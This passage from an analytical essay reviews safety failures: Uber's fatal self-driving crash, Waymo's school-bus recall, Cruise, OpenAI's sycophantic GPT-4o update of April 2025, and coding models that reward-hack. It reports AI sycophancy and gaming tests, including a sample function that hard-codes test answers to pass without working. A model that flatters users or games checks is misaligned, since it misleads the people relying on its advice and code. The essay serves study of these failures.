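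Uber had cameras pointing at its operators but rarely checked the video. Even so, between April 2017 and February 2018 it caught 18 operators breaking its rule against using phones. It dismissed nine and retrained the rest. So managers had direct evidence that operators were not always watching the road, and they had just removed the colleague who might have noticed. The Board found no sign that anyone had reviewed video of this operator before the crash, and she had received a performance reward at the end of 2017.

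Accident investigators use "safety culture" to mean the shared values, attitudes and skills that shape how an organisation deals with risk. The term can be a convenient explanation, since an investigator who looks for a weak culture in a company after a fatal accident will probably find one. Uber's earlier record had not looked alarming. Its cars had been in 37 crashes and incidents while driving themselves since September 2016, and in 33 of them another vehicle had struck the test car.

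But the Board supported its finding with specific gaps that existed before the crash. Uber's self-driving group had more than 1,000 employees but no safety department, formal safety plan or dedicated safety manager. Safety duties fell to the head of operations, who had no experience of safety management. The group often ignored its own drug-testing policy and did not test the operator even after the crash. It also knew that people crossed roads outside crosswalks. Its cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and it trained operators on a closed course with motorised dummies that stepped into the road, but it had not designed its software to account for people crossing outside crosswalks.

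The Board listed two contributing factors outside the company. The pedestrian, who had a high level of methamphetamine in her blood, crossed in front of an approaching car, and Arizona supervised automated vehicle testing too loosely.

### What Uber changed

Uber stopped testing on public roads the next day. It started again nine months later on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at up to 25 mph. By then its engineers had moved their radars to another frequency so that Volvo's emergency braking could stay on. The software now kept an object's earlier positions when its label changed, and it allowed for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. The engineers had also removed the one-second delay, let the car brake to soften an unavoidable crash, and allowed braking to build up four times as fast.

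Uber also went back to putting two employees in each car, and installed a new camera that alerted both the driver and a supervisor when the driver looked away for several seconds. It set up a safety department separate from the engineers who developed and tested the system, and hired experienced safety managers to run it.

When Uber simulated the Tempe crash with its new software, the car recognised the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and began braking in time. Engineers can usually prevent a crash they already know about, so the simulation is weak evidence of how the software would handle other emergencies. Uber also reported no increase in false alarms, but only at speeds up to 25 mph. Still, none of these repairs needed a scientific discovery, and Uber made them in nine months. The crash is therefore mainly evidence against the claim that organisations release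 only safe systems. Uber had released the cars onto a public road, although it had not yet started selling driverless rides in them.

### Waymo's cars and human drivers

Waymo's record is the strongest evidence in favour of safety by default. Its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, according to Waymo's published safety data. The company compares its crashes on ordinary streets with the number human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places. It counts crashes regardless of who was at fault.

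| Type of crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| An airbag inflated in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |
| Injury, two vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| Injury to a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Injury to a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Injury to a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% |
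| Injury, one vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 | 48% |

The counts in the top three rows are approximate, worked out from Waymo's percentages and the number of crashes it says it avoided.

Three serious crashes is a small enough number that luck could have made it somewhat higher or lower, so Waymo calculates 95% confidence intervals. Applying a standard formula for rare events to the counts in the table gives a reduction of roughly 85% to 99% in serious crashes and 79% to 85% in all injury crashes. Luck is therefore very unlikely to explain the difference. These ranges do not cover mistakes in the human benchmark, so how the benchmark was built matters more than luck.

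Waymo's researchers calculate human crash rates from police crash records and estimates of miles driven in the counties where Waymo operates most, counting only passenger vehicles on the kinds of street its cars use. They then adjust for location. For example, if human drivers have six injury crashes per million miles in a city centre and two in the suburbs, a company that drives 80% of its miles in the centre should be compared with a rate of 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 2 = 5.2, even if the citywide average is 3. The researchers also correct for unreported crashes, using a government estimate that 32% of human injury crashes are never reported to the police. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would fall from 82% to about 74%. They make no such correction for airbag or serious-injury crashes, which probably biases those comparisons slightly against Waymo.

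Waymo's safety advantage depends heavily on the crash rate of local human drivers. Waymo's own injury crash rate is nearly the same in Phoenix and San Francisco, at 0.56 and 0.67 per million miles. But the human rate is 1.95 in Phoenix and 6.71 in San Francisco, so Waymo's rate is 71% lower in Phoenix and 90% lower in San Francisco.

The benchmark also includes drunk and distracted drivers and people in old cars. A sober, attentive driver in a new car would be harder to beat. But the public wants to know whether replacing today's traffic with Waymo's cars would make the streets safer, and the average is the right comparison for that. The figures leave out freeways and come from cities with little snow. Waymo says it hasn't driven enough miles to judge deaths separately. Quartz adds that the cars travel only on urban roads the company has already mapped.

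### Who did the studies

The methods have been peer reviewed. Kusano and colleagues, Waymo's own researchers, published a comparison covering 56.7 million miles in *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025. Waymo's summary of the paper reports 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, 82% fewer for both cyclists and motorcyclists, and 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good, Even the Skeptics Are Running Out* puts the reduction in suspected serious injuries at 85%. These results have held up or improved as the distance grew almost fivefold.

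Swiss Re, an insurance company, led a separate study of 3.8 million miles driven by Waymo cars, which had 76% fewer property damage claims than human drivers and no injury claims. A later study covered 25 million miles and also compared Waymo with human-driven cars from 2018 to 2021, which have better safety equipment. Waymo still had 86% fewer property claims and 90% fewer injury claims, so the age of human-driven cars explains little of its advantage. These studies are more independent than Waymo's own, but not fully, since three of the six people who wrote the first one, Gode, Chen and Victor, also wrote papers for Waymo.

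A company's research on its own product is less worrying in Waymo's case than in most. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, requires Waymo to report its crashes, including minor ones. Waymo also publishes the mileage and list of crashes used in its calculations, so outside researchers can repeat them.

### How Waymo decides that software is ready

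Before releasing new software, Waymo tests it against set criteria covering the vehicle, its driving and how the company operates it. Waymo also prepares a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the remaining risk is reasonable. Some tests compare the software with a model of a sober driver whose eyes are on the hazard, a higher standard than the crash statistics use. In one study, Waymo's researchers reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with the software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver.

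An outside auditor has examined Waymo's remote assistance team, which responds to queries from cars in confusing situations. But Waymo's own committees decide on releases and repairs. Outsiders can use crash reports to check the results of those decisions, but only after the cars are on the road.

### The school buses

One of Waymo's releases in 2025 made its cars worse at waiting for stopped school buses. American drivers must wait when a school bus stops with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, because children may be crossing. Waymo's cars stopped or slowed down for these buses and then sometimes drove past them.

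According to Waymo's explanation in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the company had designed its software not to obstruct buses and other priority vehicles. A release that reached most of the cars in mid-September changed how the software predicted the behavior of other road users. As a result, the software could wrongly determine that a car waiting for a school bus was in the bus's way, and drive the car on to clear the road. This was a specification failure. Both rules were sensible, but Waymo had not made sure that waiting for children took priority over getting out of the way.

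| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 22 September 2025 | First known case, which Waymo found through its own monitoring |
| October | Waymo's engineers identify the cause; NHTSA opens an investigation on the 17th |
| 30 October | A Waymo committee decides to repair the software outside the normal schedule |
| 5 to 17 November | Waymo updates all 3,067 affected cars |
| 2 December | Waymo's Safety Board decides on a formal recall |
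| 12 January 2026 | A Waymo car passes another stopped school bus in Austin |
| 9 November 2026 | NHTSA announces an inquiry into whether the repair worked |

Waymo finished its updates eight weeks after the first known case and knew of no collisions, while Facebook took about three years to remove the extra weight from angry reactions. Waymo's monitoring worked, at least at first, and because the company owns all its cars, it updated every one without waiting for owners to bring them in.

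Waymo's record in Austin is less reassuring. By 24 November the city's school district had counted 19 school bus violations and asked Waymo to stop driving when children were travelling to and from school. In *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), NHTSA asked Waymo whether it would comply. Waymo declined to stop because it believed its recent updates were enough, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

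The January incident had a different immediate cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account, describes how the empty Waymo car stopped for the bus and sent a remote worker in Michigan a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. Five human-driven vehicles also passed the bus that morning. Waymo had included the remote worker as a safeguard, but the car followed the worker's wrong answer. The Board has not yet determined a probable cause.

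Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA knows about took place after Waymo said it had finished the repair. The agency's new inquiry covers 2,895 cars. St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (2026) reports that Waymo says it has had no school bus citation since March. Later updates may have solved the problem, but schools were closed for much of the summer, and a citation requires somebody to notice the offence.

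Nobody has published how many stopped school buses Waymo's cars meet, so the rate at which they fail to stop is unknown. Waymo's low crash rate doesn't show this either, because a car that passes a bus illegally without hitting anyone isn't counted in the injury figures, however close a child was.

### Other recalls

Waymo has had other failures in 2026. One recall, described in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), covers cars that might slow down for a flooded lane on a faster road and then drive into the water. Another, described in a letter from NHTSA to the company, covers cars that could enter a closed freeway construction zone and continue at speed. NHTSA also opened an investigation, *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), into a January crash in Santa Monica that injured a child.

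For the floods and the construction zones, Waymo used the engineer's fail-safe remedy of limiting where and when its cars could drive while it worked on a permanent repair. NHTSA records that every affected car had tighter weather restrictions by 20 April, before the flood recall was filed. Waymo could have done the same for school buses by keeping its cars off the road for a few hours on school days, but chose not to. The construction zone recall also shows why it matters that Waymo's safety figures don't cover freeway driving.

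### Cruise

Cruise, a self-driving company owned by General Motors, also ran cars without drivers in San Francisco. On 2 October 2023 a human driver hit a pedestrian there, throwing her into the path of a Cruise car. The car braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. Pulling over is sensible after most collisions, but the software had not detected that she was under the car.

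California suspended Cruise's permits three weeks later, partly because officials said the company had not shown them the footage of the dragging. Cruise disputed this. It then withdrew its driverless cars nationwide, and its chief executive resigned. A law firm that Cruise hired to investigate blamed poor leadership and an adversarial attitude towards regulators. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024. The software fault was serious but repairable, and Cruise harmed itself more by how it dealt with officials afterwards.

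### Why the results differed

Regulation does not explain much of the difference in safety between Uber and Waymo. Arizona let Uber test without an application or a safety plan, and the NTSB found in late 2019 that the state had still not tightened its rules for cars with an operator inside. Waymo has driven more miles around Phoenix than anywhere else, so permissive rules did not prevent a good record. Regulators had more influence after something went wrong. Arizona suspended Uber's testing eight days after the crash, and California's suspension ended Cruise's service in San Francisco. Mandatory crash reports are also a large part of why outsiders can trust Waymo's figures.

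Money mattered at Uber, where using one operator per car allowed more testing. But Cruise also had a rich parent company, General Motors, and that did not save it. Time probably helped Waymo, which began as a Google project in 2009. Uber set up its self-driving group in 2015 and had the fatal crash three years later. The comparison is also somewhat unfair, because it sets Uber's experimental system in 2018 against Waymo's commercial service in 2026. A single death cannot establish that Uber's cars were more dangerous per mile than Waymo's were at the same stage. The case against Uber is based on the Board's findings about its design and management.

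Having a person in the driver's seat may have made Uber less careful. Its engineers could leave the hardest emergencies to the operator, and when she failed to respond in time, investigators named her inattention as the probable cause. Waymo has no driver to rely on or blame, and it receives the insurance claims when its cars cause damage, which gives it a direct financial reason to prevent crashes. That reason is weaker when a car passes a school bus without hitting anyone, which may be why Waymo was less cautious around school buses.

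Poor management is the best-supported explanation for Uber's crash. The company had seldom checked its cameras, had turned off the car's factory braking system and had removed the second operator. It corrected all three within nine months. There is less evidence about Waymo's management, and most of it comes from Waymo. No investigator has published an examination of Waymo's decisions as thorough as the Board's report on Uber, though the Board's open investigation into the school buses could lead to one.

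## The ChatGPT update that flattered its users, April 2025

A chatbot that agrees too readily is harder to recognise as a safety problem than a car that doesn't brake. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, which was then ChatGPT's default model. The new version flattered users, but it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI withdrew it within days.

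OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on 2 May, describes how the company trained, tested and released the update. Willison (2025), a software developer, had called OpenAI's first explanation "relatively thin" but compared this one to a good engineering report on an outage. OpenAI's post is still the company's own account and includes no test scores, so outsiders can't check how good the results looked.

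### How OpenAI updated and checked ChatGPT

OpenAI added GPT-4o to ChatGPT in May 2024 and made five major updates to its personality and helpfulness over the following year. For each update, engineers started with a model already trained to predict text, trained it on ideal answers from people or other models, then trained it further with several reward signals.

The signals reflected whether an answer was correct, helpful and safe, whether users liked it, and whether it followed the Model Spec, OpenAI's public statement of how its models should behave. The engineers chose how much weight to give each signal. They often tested many small changes separately, then combined them into one model and ran four kinds of checks on it.

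| Check | What it covered | Result in April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Mathematics, coding, conversation, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Expert testing | Experienced staff talked to the model and judged how it behaved | Some testers felt it was slightly off |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus answers on subjects such as suicide and health | OpenAI mentions no warning |
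| A/B test | Thumbs up and down, side-by-side choices and usage patterns among a small group of users | Users seemed to like it |

A model had to pass OpenAI's safety evaluations before release. OpenAI also tested for deception and made-up facts, but it used those results mainly to track progress, not to block a release. The most advanced models went through further tests for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. None of these tests suited sycophancy well, because the user who receives a flattering answer usually isn't malicious, and the answer may contain nothing that would fail a safety test.

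### The thumbs-up signal

The April update combined several changes, including new ways to use feedback from users, memories of earlier conversations and more recent data. One change added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI had good reason to use the buttons, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But people also tend to approve of answers that agree with them.

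OpenAI initially concluded that each change had looked beneficial on its own, but that together they weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". ChatGPT's memory feature made the flattery worse in some cases, though the company had no evidence that it did so broadly.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how this can happen. A woman tells the chatbot that she wants to leave her job and put her savings into a café, and asks what it thinks. Answer A likes the menu but warns that her forecast sales won't cover the rent. Answer B calls the plan brave and tells her to trust herself. The main signal gives A 0.80 and B 0.60. The approval score, estimated from earlier clicks, is 0.55 for A and 0.85 for B. Training uses a weighted total:

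score = m × main signal + a × approval

| Version | m | a | Answer A (candid) | Answer B (flattering) | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 1 | 0 | 0.800 | 0.600 | A |
| Approval score added | 1 | 0.5 | 1.075 | 1.025 | A |
| Main signal weakened | 0.7 | 0 | 0.560 | 0.420 | A |
| Both changes | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.835 | 0.845 | B |

An engineer who tested either change alone would find that the candid answer still scored higher. Adding the approval score after reducing the main signal's weight puts the flattering answer ahead. With the main signal at full strength, the approval score would need a weight above two-thirds to have that effect. In real training the shift is gradual, and a model drifts towards flattery over many thousands of answers.

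The A/B test counted the same clicks, so it was poorly suited to finding the fault. Facebook had a similar problem when it judged fixes to its feed by the engagement figures those fixes were meant to correct. In both cases the system did what its makers rewarded. Whether the flattery also counts as reward hacking depends on how much one thinks it defeated the purpose of the buttons.

In a shorter explanation on 29 April, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. The woman with the café might click thumbs up today and regret the advice in six months, but the button records only her first reaction.

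### The release and the rollback

OpenAI staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while", and the company had researchers working on related problems, such as emotional reliance on chatbots. But none of this work had yet produced a sycophancy test that a new version had to pass before release. The expert testers did not identify sycophancy as a problem. Some worried more about a change in tone and style, and others said only that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off.

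OpenAI had to decide whether these impressions were reason enough to hold back an update with good scores. It released the update because the users who had tried it seemed to like it, and later called that decision "the wrong call".

The decision is understandable but harder to defend. Any new personality will feel odd to somebody who knows the old one well, and a company that stopped whenever a tester said so would release very little. But waiting would have done almost no harm, since OpenAI expected the update to be so subtle that it didn't announce it in advance. A few more weeks of testing might have shown what was bothering the testers.

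| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | OpenAI starts releasing the update |
| Friday 25 April | The release is complete |
| Sunday 27 April | After two days of monitoring, OpenAI concludes that the model is misbehaving; late that night it changes the system prompt |
| Monday 28 April | OpenAI starts restoring the earlier version, which takes about 24 hours |
| Tuesday 29 April | OpenAI publishes its first explanation |
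| Friday 2 May | OpenAI publishes the longer account |

The system prompt is a set of standing instructions that a chatbot receives with every conversation. Engineers can change it in minutes, much faster than they can retrain a model, so OpenAI used it for a temporary repair. ChatGPT had 500 million users a week at the time. OpenAI did not say how many of them talked to the flattering version.

### What OpenAI and other researchers already knew

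OpenAI says its Model Spec, which describes how the company wants its models to behave, explicitly discouraged sycophancy. Its training nevertheless rewarded different behavior.

Researchers had been measuring sycophancy since 2022. That year, Perez and colleagues automatically generated tests of model behaviour and found that larger models were more likely to repeat a user's preferred answer, according to *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026). This matters for safety by default because it suggested that building a more capable model would not alone remove the fault. *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026) credits the same team with the first systematic study of sycophancy.

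The next major study was *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), which Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2024) presented at ICLR. They tested five chatbots from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In one experiment, each chatbot commented on mathematical solutions, arguments and poems, first without knowing the user's opinion of them and then with that opinion added to the request. A user's opinion doesn't change the quality of a poem, so the comments should have stayed much the same. The researchers counted how often the second set of comments was more positive than the first, and found that the chatbots consistently adjusted their comments to suit the user. In other tests, the chatbots wrongly admitted mistakes and repeated users' errors.

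Sharma and colleagues then looked for a cause in human judgments that Anthropic had published, of the kind developers use to train a model that scores answers. People tended to favour answers that matched a user's existing beliefs. When the researchers selected answers that the scoring model rated highly, those answers were sometimes more sycophantic and less truthful. The researchers concluded that human preferences were probably part of the cause.

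OpenAI added its thumbs-up signal about 18 months after this paper appeared. The signal relied on the same kind of judgment, made with less care. The researchers had published their tests and code, so OpenAI could have run them on every new version with little effort. In OpenAI's defence, those tests mostly measured whether a model changed its facts or opinions to please the user, so they might have missed a model that got its facts right but encouraged a user's anger. Tests for that kind of validation came later.

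### What OpenAI promised

OpenAI said it would treat problems with personality, deception, reliability and made-up facts as possible reasons to block a release, even when the evidence was a tester's impression and the A/B test looked good. It was adding sycophancy tests to its pre-release checks and planned to let volunteers try some new versions first. It also promised to announce small updates and list their known limitations.

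In its first explanation, OpenAI had also promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction when using feedback and to let users choose among several personalities. Offering a choice of personalities is a mixed remedy for flattery, because the people who most want a chatbot to agree with them can choose one that does.

OpenAI said one of its biggest lessons was that people had begun to use ChatGPT for "deeply personal advice", which the company had seen much less of a year before. This is a fair excuse for not making such advice the main focus of safety work in 2024, but a weaker one for April 2025, when OpenAI already had a research project on emotional reliance.

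*This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026), a study of 106 language models, notes that OpenAI later added a reward signal to training to counter sycophancy. This matches LeCun's 2019 recommendation to add a term to the objective once a bad effect has appeared.

### Sycophancy in the models of 2025 and 2026

Researchers have since built tests for particular kinds of sycophancy. SYCON Bench pressures a model over several turns and records how soon and how often it changes its position. BrokenMath gives models math problems with a false premise. ELEPHANT measures excessive support for the image users want to have of themselves, which is close to what went wrong in April 2025. SycEval separates cases where a model gives in to a user and ends up right from those where it ends up wrong, a useful distinction because a good assistant should sometimes change its answer.

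In *SWAY*, Bhalla and Gligorić (2026) measured how much a model's agreement with a claim shifts between wording that leans towards the claim and wording that leans against it. The six models they tested became more sycophantic as the wording expressed more certainty. Telling a model not to be sycophantic helped moderately and sometimes backfired. Telling it to first consider what it would answer if the user had suggested the opposite reduced sycophancy to nearly zero, and the model still responded to real evidence.

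So an easy remedy exists, at least for this kind of test. Flattery may be harder to remove from a chatbot that a company also wants to seem friendly. *Pander Score* (2026) cites an April 2026 *Nature* paper in which Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher report that training models to be warm can make them less accurate and more sycophantic. OpenAI's April 2025 update was also an attempt to improve the model's personality.

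The broadest comparison is *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026). The researchers sent 60 standard messages to 102 models from 17 companies, each asking for advice on a decision and stating which way the user was leaning. They found no tendency for models to become more sycophantic over time, but the average model was about as sycophantic as the chatbot in their own experiment, which gave 63% more arguments for the user's leaning than against it.

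### How flattering advice affects people

The same experiment gives the best evidence so far on whether sycophantic advice changes what people do. Each of its 1,500 participants faced ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how to invest some money or how much to give to a stranger. They first said which way they were leaning. Conlon and Schwardmann then randomly assigned them to decide alone, after talking to an ordinary chatbot, or after talking to one instructed to be more sycophantic.

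If flattery makes people more extreme, it should widen the gap between those who lean in opposite directions. Suppose people who lean towards generosity give $6 on average and the others give $2. A harmful chatbot would widen that $4 gap, and a useful one might narrow it.

| | Ordinary chatbot | More sycophantic chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| How much likelier it was to raise an argument that supported the user | 29 percentage points | 59 percentage points |
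| Gap between opposite-leaning people, compared with no chatbot | Narrower by 0.22 standard deviations | No clear difference |

Of 249 researchers who predicted the result, 82% wrongly expected the gap to widen. The ordinary chatbot favoured the user's side but still mentioned facts and objections that the user had not considered. On questions with a correct answer, it made people more accurate. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that people who expect a chatbot to flatter them discount the flattery. This fits their finding that participants who used AI at least weekly moved further from their first leaning than the others did.

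The study is reassuring about ordinary decisions but provides little evidence about the people most at risk. Someone who is becoming delusional may not discount praise, and a few such people could be seriously harmed without affecting the average across 1,500 participants. Nobody knows how the April version of GPT-4o would have scored in this experiment.

Other experiments have found more harm, mostly when the chatbot was told to flatter. Conlon and Schwardmann summarise one by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in which people who consulted a sycophantic chatbot about a personal conflict were less willing to repair the relationship than people who consulted a chatbot designed to resist flattery. The experiment had no group without a chatbot, so we can't tell which of the two chatbots changed people's minds. *From Preference Data to Personalization* reports that Cheng and colleagues also found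 that chatbots approved of users' actions more often than humans did, even when the actions were unsafe or unethical. Rathje and colleagues (2025) found that standard models had no effect on opinions about four divisive political issues, though models told to be sycophantic, or to avoid sycophancy, sometimes did.

In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, people found the more sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable, and there was weak evidence that they were less willing to use it again. This may strengthen the commercial case for safety by default, since companies may lose customers if they take flattery too far. OpenAI's A/B test had suggested the opposite preference, perhaps because it relied partly on quick clicks or because the April model flattered people less heavily than the experiment's chatbot. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) warns against judging chatbots by user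 approval alone and notes that an assistant can be supportive and still criticise.

### The lawsuits over ChatGPT

Private plaintiffs were the first to sue OpenAI over sycophancy. MLex's *OpenAI, Sam Altman face 7 new suits in CA state courts* (2025) reports that plaintiffs in seven suits filed in November 2025 accused the company of releasing GPT-4o too early, despite internal warnings that it was "dangerously sycophantic". If the plaintiffs are right, OpenAI knew about the fault in 2024, before the April 2025 update.

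Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026. The Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) calls sycophancy a design feature, intended to draw users into longer conversations "regardless of truth or safety". It also alleges that OpenAI compressed the safety testing of the original GPT-4o into one week to launch a day before Google released a competing model. One of its examples is a man who came to believe, over weeks of conversation, that he had made a revolutionary discovery in mathematics. A former OpenAI safety researcher who examined the logs found that ChatGPT had agreed with him in 86% of its messages and flattered him in 91%.

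Less than two weeks later, New York's attorney general, acting for a coalition of 42 states, demanded documents from OpenAI, including details of ChatGPT's sycophancy, according to eWeek's *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing*. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it was cooperating and took the states' concerns seriously.

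Eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that their main accusation is that the company made unfounded claims about safety, especially to parents. The states say that ChatGPT encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. They cite some models' sycophancy as evidence that the company was manipulating users to increase engagement and make them dependent.

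OpenAI replied that it had "industry-leading age-specific protections" that many other AI products lack, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). It said no system could be perfect and that it would keep working with experts on further safeguards. It had introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) notes that all the incidents in the suits may predate that version. It also reports that the watchdog Common Sense Media found some of the teen version's protections did not work as intended.

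No court has yet ruled on any of these allegations. The claim about motive is the hardest to reconcile with the events of April 2025, because a company that wanted maximum flattery is unlikely to have withdrawn its most flattering model after four days. But the rollback doesn't show that OpenAI objected to a milder level of agreement that kept people talking.

The suits also cover far more than the April update. Florida's complaint includes a 16-year-old boy who died by suicide after long conversations with GPT-4o. According to the dates in the complaint, he died before OpenAI released the update. If GPT-4o contributed to his death, it was an earlier version of the model that did so, and OpenAI responded to the flattering update by restoring an earlier version.

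### A fast repair of a known fault

OpenAI began restoring the old model four days after it started releasing the new one. Waymo's school bus update took eight weeks, and Facebook's change to angry reactions took about three years. The rollback is one of the best examples of LeCun's view that engineers notice bad effects and correct them. OpenAI also published an explanation in which it admitted a bad decision, which companies seldom do unless forced.

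The repair was unusually easy because OpenAI controls the computers that run ChatGPT and could replace the model for everyone within about a day. It also helped that the flattery was so heavy that the problem was clear within a weekend. People have no obvious reason to complain about a model that favours them only slightly, as the average model still does.

OpenAI was at fault even if it did not know that this version was sycophantic. It knew that GPT-4o was at risk of sycophancy, it had told its models to avoid it, and researchers had measured it in OpenAI's earlier models. Without a test for sycophancy, the company had only the testers' unease to go on, and it gave more weight to users' clicks. Its larger mistake came earlier, when it failed to test for a behaviour that its own rules discouraged.

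I therefore give the quick repair less weight than the release.

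## Coding models that cheat on tests, 2016 to 2026

Companies that sell coding models have a strong commercial reason to stop them faking results. Users may like a chatbot that flatters them, but nobody who pays for a program wants one that doesn't work. These companies can also check the code by running tests, which is an old and easy method. If ordinary engineering makes any AI product safe, it should make coding models safe. Yet coding models have often passed tests without doing the work, and researchers had described the underlying problem almost ten years earlier.

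### What researchers knew in 2016

The best-known description is in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), which defines an accident as a case in which a designer has a certain task in mind but the system produces "harmful and unexpected results". Much of the public debate at the time concerned superintelligent machines. Amodei and colleagues thought such scenarios could lead to needless speculation, so they wrote about an office-cleaning robot.

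Reward hacking is one of their five problems, and they gave six general causes of it:

| Cause | Example |
|---|---|
| The system sees only part of what matters | A robot rewarded for seeing no mess closes its eyes |
| The system is complicated | More parts mean more bugs for it to exploit |
| The reward depends on an abstract idea | A model that judges quality gives high marks to strange inputs |
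| A measure stops working once it becomes a target (Goodhart's law) | A robot rewarded for using bleach pours it down the drain |
| The reward feeds on itself | Popular advertisements appear in larger type, which makes them more popular |
| Some physical device has to compute the reward | A game-playing agent tampers with the sensor that counts its score |

OpenAI later encountered a harmless feedback loop in its reward training. According to Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, the company tried to give ChatGPT a "nerdy" personality, but the scoring model it used happened to give higher scores to replies about goblins and gremlins. OpenAI trained new models on those replies, and several versions of ChatGPT kept mentioning such creatures.

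Amodei and colleagues also anticipated the argument LeCun would make in 2019. They wrote that the causes above make a good objective hard for anyone to choose, even though bad objectives might seem to reflect "failures in competence by individual designers". They conceded that engineers could often correct such problems during normal development, without much harm, in the fairly simple systems of 2016.

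Amodei and colleagues proposed ten remedies. Five concern the reward. Designers could combine different measures, cap the total, train the scoring model in advance and then freeze it, or harden that model against inputs that fool it. They could also replace the model with a second agent that looks for bad work with a high score. Three remedies concern the system that earns the reward. Designers could penalise plans to tamper with the reward, keep the system from learning how the reward works, or make it indifferent to things it should not try to change. The last two are careful engineering and trip wires, which are deliberate weaknesses that set off an alarm if the system exploits them. The researchers thought that fully solving the problem would be very difficult.

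Raji and Dobbe have since faulted this kind of work for paying too little attention to real accidents, but it did reach the people who build products. Dario Amodei, then at Google, now runs Anthropic, which Chris Olah also helped to found. John Schulman had already helped to found OpenAI. Their companies therefore already knew of the hazard when their coding models began to cheat.

### The boat that never finished the race

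In OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (December 2016), Amodei and Jack Clark describe training an agent to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. The game gives points for hitting targets along the course, not for progress towards the finish. They had assumed that the score would reflect the aim of finishing the race.

The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but on average scored 20% more than human players. Clark and Amodei called this harmless in a game, but wrote that such behaviour "contravenes the basic engineering principle that systems should be reliable and predictable".

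They suggested letting the agent imitate human players, having people rate its behaviour, or training it on many games so that it could infer the goal of a race. They noted that the last approach could fail, because an agent that has learned from games with only a small penalty for leaving the road may treat leaving a real road as minor.

### Why automatic tests invite cheating

A software test runs a program on a known input and compares the result with the expected answer. Companies also use tests to train coding models. The model writes code, a computer runs the tests, and the model gets a reward if they pass. This takes no human judgment, so engineers can repeat it on a very large scale. But the tests are still a proxy objective, because the customer wants code that works on every input.

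Suppose a payroll company needs a function that counts the working days between two dates in England, leaving out weekends and public holidays. The tests check three periods:

| First day | Last day | Expected answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 December 2025 | 5 December 2025 | 5 |
| 22 December 2025 | 26 December 2025 | 3 |
| 1 January 2026 | 2 January 2026 | 1 |

A correct solution needs a calendar and a list of holidays. This one has neither:

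```
def working_days(start, end):
    if start == "2025-12-01": return 5
    if start == "2025-12-22": return 3
    if start == "2026-01-01": return 1
    return 0
```

The model's code passes all three tests, but for the week of 5 January 2026 it returns 0, so the payroll program pays nobody. Programmers call writing code this way special-casing or hard-coding. A fourth test that the model had not seen would expose it immediately.

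Training can make occasional cheating common. In a hypothetical example, a model hard-codes the answers in 2% of its attempts and tries honestly in the rest. Hard-coded attempts always pass, while honest ones pass 30% of the time because the problems are hard. Out of 1,000 attempts, 20 hard-coded and 294 honest ones pass. Engineers train the next version only on those 314 attempts, and it uses each approach as often as that approach appeared among them. It therefore cheats in 20 ÷ 314, or 6.4%, of its attempts, and the share keeps growing as the process is repeated.

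| Round of training | Cheating, hard problems (honest attempts pass 30%) | Cheating, easy problems (honest attempts pass 95%) |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 2.0% | 2.0% |
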